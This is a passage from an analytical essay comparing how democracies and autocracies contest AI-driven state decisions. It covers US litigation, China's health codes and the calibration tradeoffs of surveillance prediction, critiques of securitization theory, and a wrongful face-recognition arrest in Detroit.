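The American case also contradicts the claim that democracies hide their political aims behind technical necessity. The Trump administration openly says that it wants to win a race and dominate AI, but it hides the standards by which officials judge a model and the authority they rely on. Biden's order fits the claim better because it uses careful language about risk and testing, but it is also explicit about civil rights.

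Open litigation in the United States is further evidence that democracies do not succeed in making these choices look too technical to dispute. Protect Democracy's lawsuit has made the government list what it is withholding and give its legal grounds, though it has not produced the framework. Anthropic's lawsuits made the Pentagon defend its reasons in court. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports a White House spokesperson's reply that officials would not "broadcast" even unclassified details to everyone. A court might still side with the government. Contestability does not require that challengers win, but it is much less useful if they need years to find out what they are challenging.

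### When an autocrat's mistakes show

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI forces authoritarian rulers into choices that are hard to conceal. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging people. Suppose a system checks a million people, ten of whom are opponents of the regime, and is right 99% of the time. It will probably catch all ten but will also flag about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is an opponent. A stricter threshold would flag fewer harmless people but miss more opponents. They call this tradeoff "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

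The main example is the health codes that China used during the pandemic, which decided whether people could travel or enter public places. A red code could confine people without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, local officials in Henan reportedly turned codes red to stop bank depositors from travelling to a protest. After demonstrations against lockdowns spread across the country that November, the government dropped many restrictions on 7 December, although the authorities detained some protesters.

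Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that AI makes such trade-offs "increasingly visible" because it moves them into thresholds, filings and security reviews. Officials can see most of these, but the public can't. In August 2022, the Chinese regulator publicized a first batch of algorithm filings from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, but citizens who know that an algorithm exists still don't know which behaviour it flags as suspicious. People noticed the errors in the health codes because a red code kept them out of a railway station. People on a secret watchlist that leads only to closer surveillance would have no such evidence.

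The arithmetic is also less decisive than Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest. They hold that no amount of computing power can solve the problem, but in their example a system that wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 would produce only about ten false alarms, which the police could check in a day. They argue more convincingly that such accuracy is hard to reach, because dissidents change their behaviour and local officials manipulate data to please their superiors.

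Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, likewise doubt that AI gives autocrats complete control. They cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a rising number of protests, though better recording might explain part of the increase. They add that deleting a post can itself alert people that something has happened. They also report that Indonesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Myanmar's military government are interested in the kind of surveillance technology China exports. Governments that tolerate very different amounts of opposition can therefore end up using the same product.

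Officials in Henan used a public health tool to hide a political decision, and protesters helped to change national policy. These cases count against the claim that authoritarian governments simply state their aims and prevent opposition. But the protesters had no right to object, and some of them lost their freedom for doing so. A comparison of contestability therefore has to consider what happens to people who oppose a policy as well as whether their opposition works.

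### Whose politics counts as normal

Using securitization theory to compare political systems raises another problem, because a measure is extraordinary only in relation to some idea of normal politics. In a 2020 article, Alison Howell and Melanie Richter-Montpetit argued that the theory idealizes the West. Wæver and Buzan, in *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, quote them as arguing that it treats normal politics as "reasoned, civilized dialogue", presents Europe as its highest form, and overlooks both colonial violence and the racial violence of ordinary liberal politics. Howell and Richter-Montpetit concluded that the theory's foundations are racist.

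Wæver and Buzan reply that "normal politics" means whatever was normal in a given society before somebody invoked a threat. They quote their 1998 book with de Wilde, which says that every society has rules, even societies where secrecy and violations of rights are routine. They point out that their main European example concerns a continent trying to escape its own violent past. They also accuse their critics of serious misquotation, including attributing to Wæver a passage by the philosopher Marina Sbisà that he had placed at the head of an article. But they accept that the phrase "normal politics" invites misunderstanding.

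Wæver and Buzan are more convincing on what the theory defines as normal, since their 1998 text explicitly allows for normal politics that is neither liberal nor fair. Their reply supports Vuori's approach of judging a measure against the same government's usual practice. But this standard can overlook abuses that were already routine. If the police have always watched a minority closely, software that helps them do so more efficiently may not count as exceptional.

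The charge is therefore still a useful warning against treating democratic practice as a fair baseline. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a blurry video. He sued, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a face match alone. Williams could contest his arrest, which many people in China or the Gulf could not have done. But a study that looked only for departures from normal politics would have missed the arrest, because Detroit police already used the software routinely.
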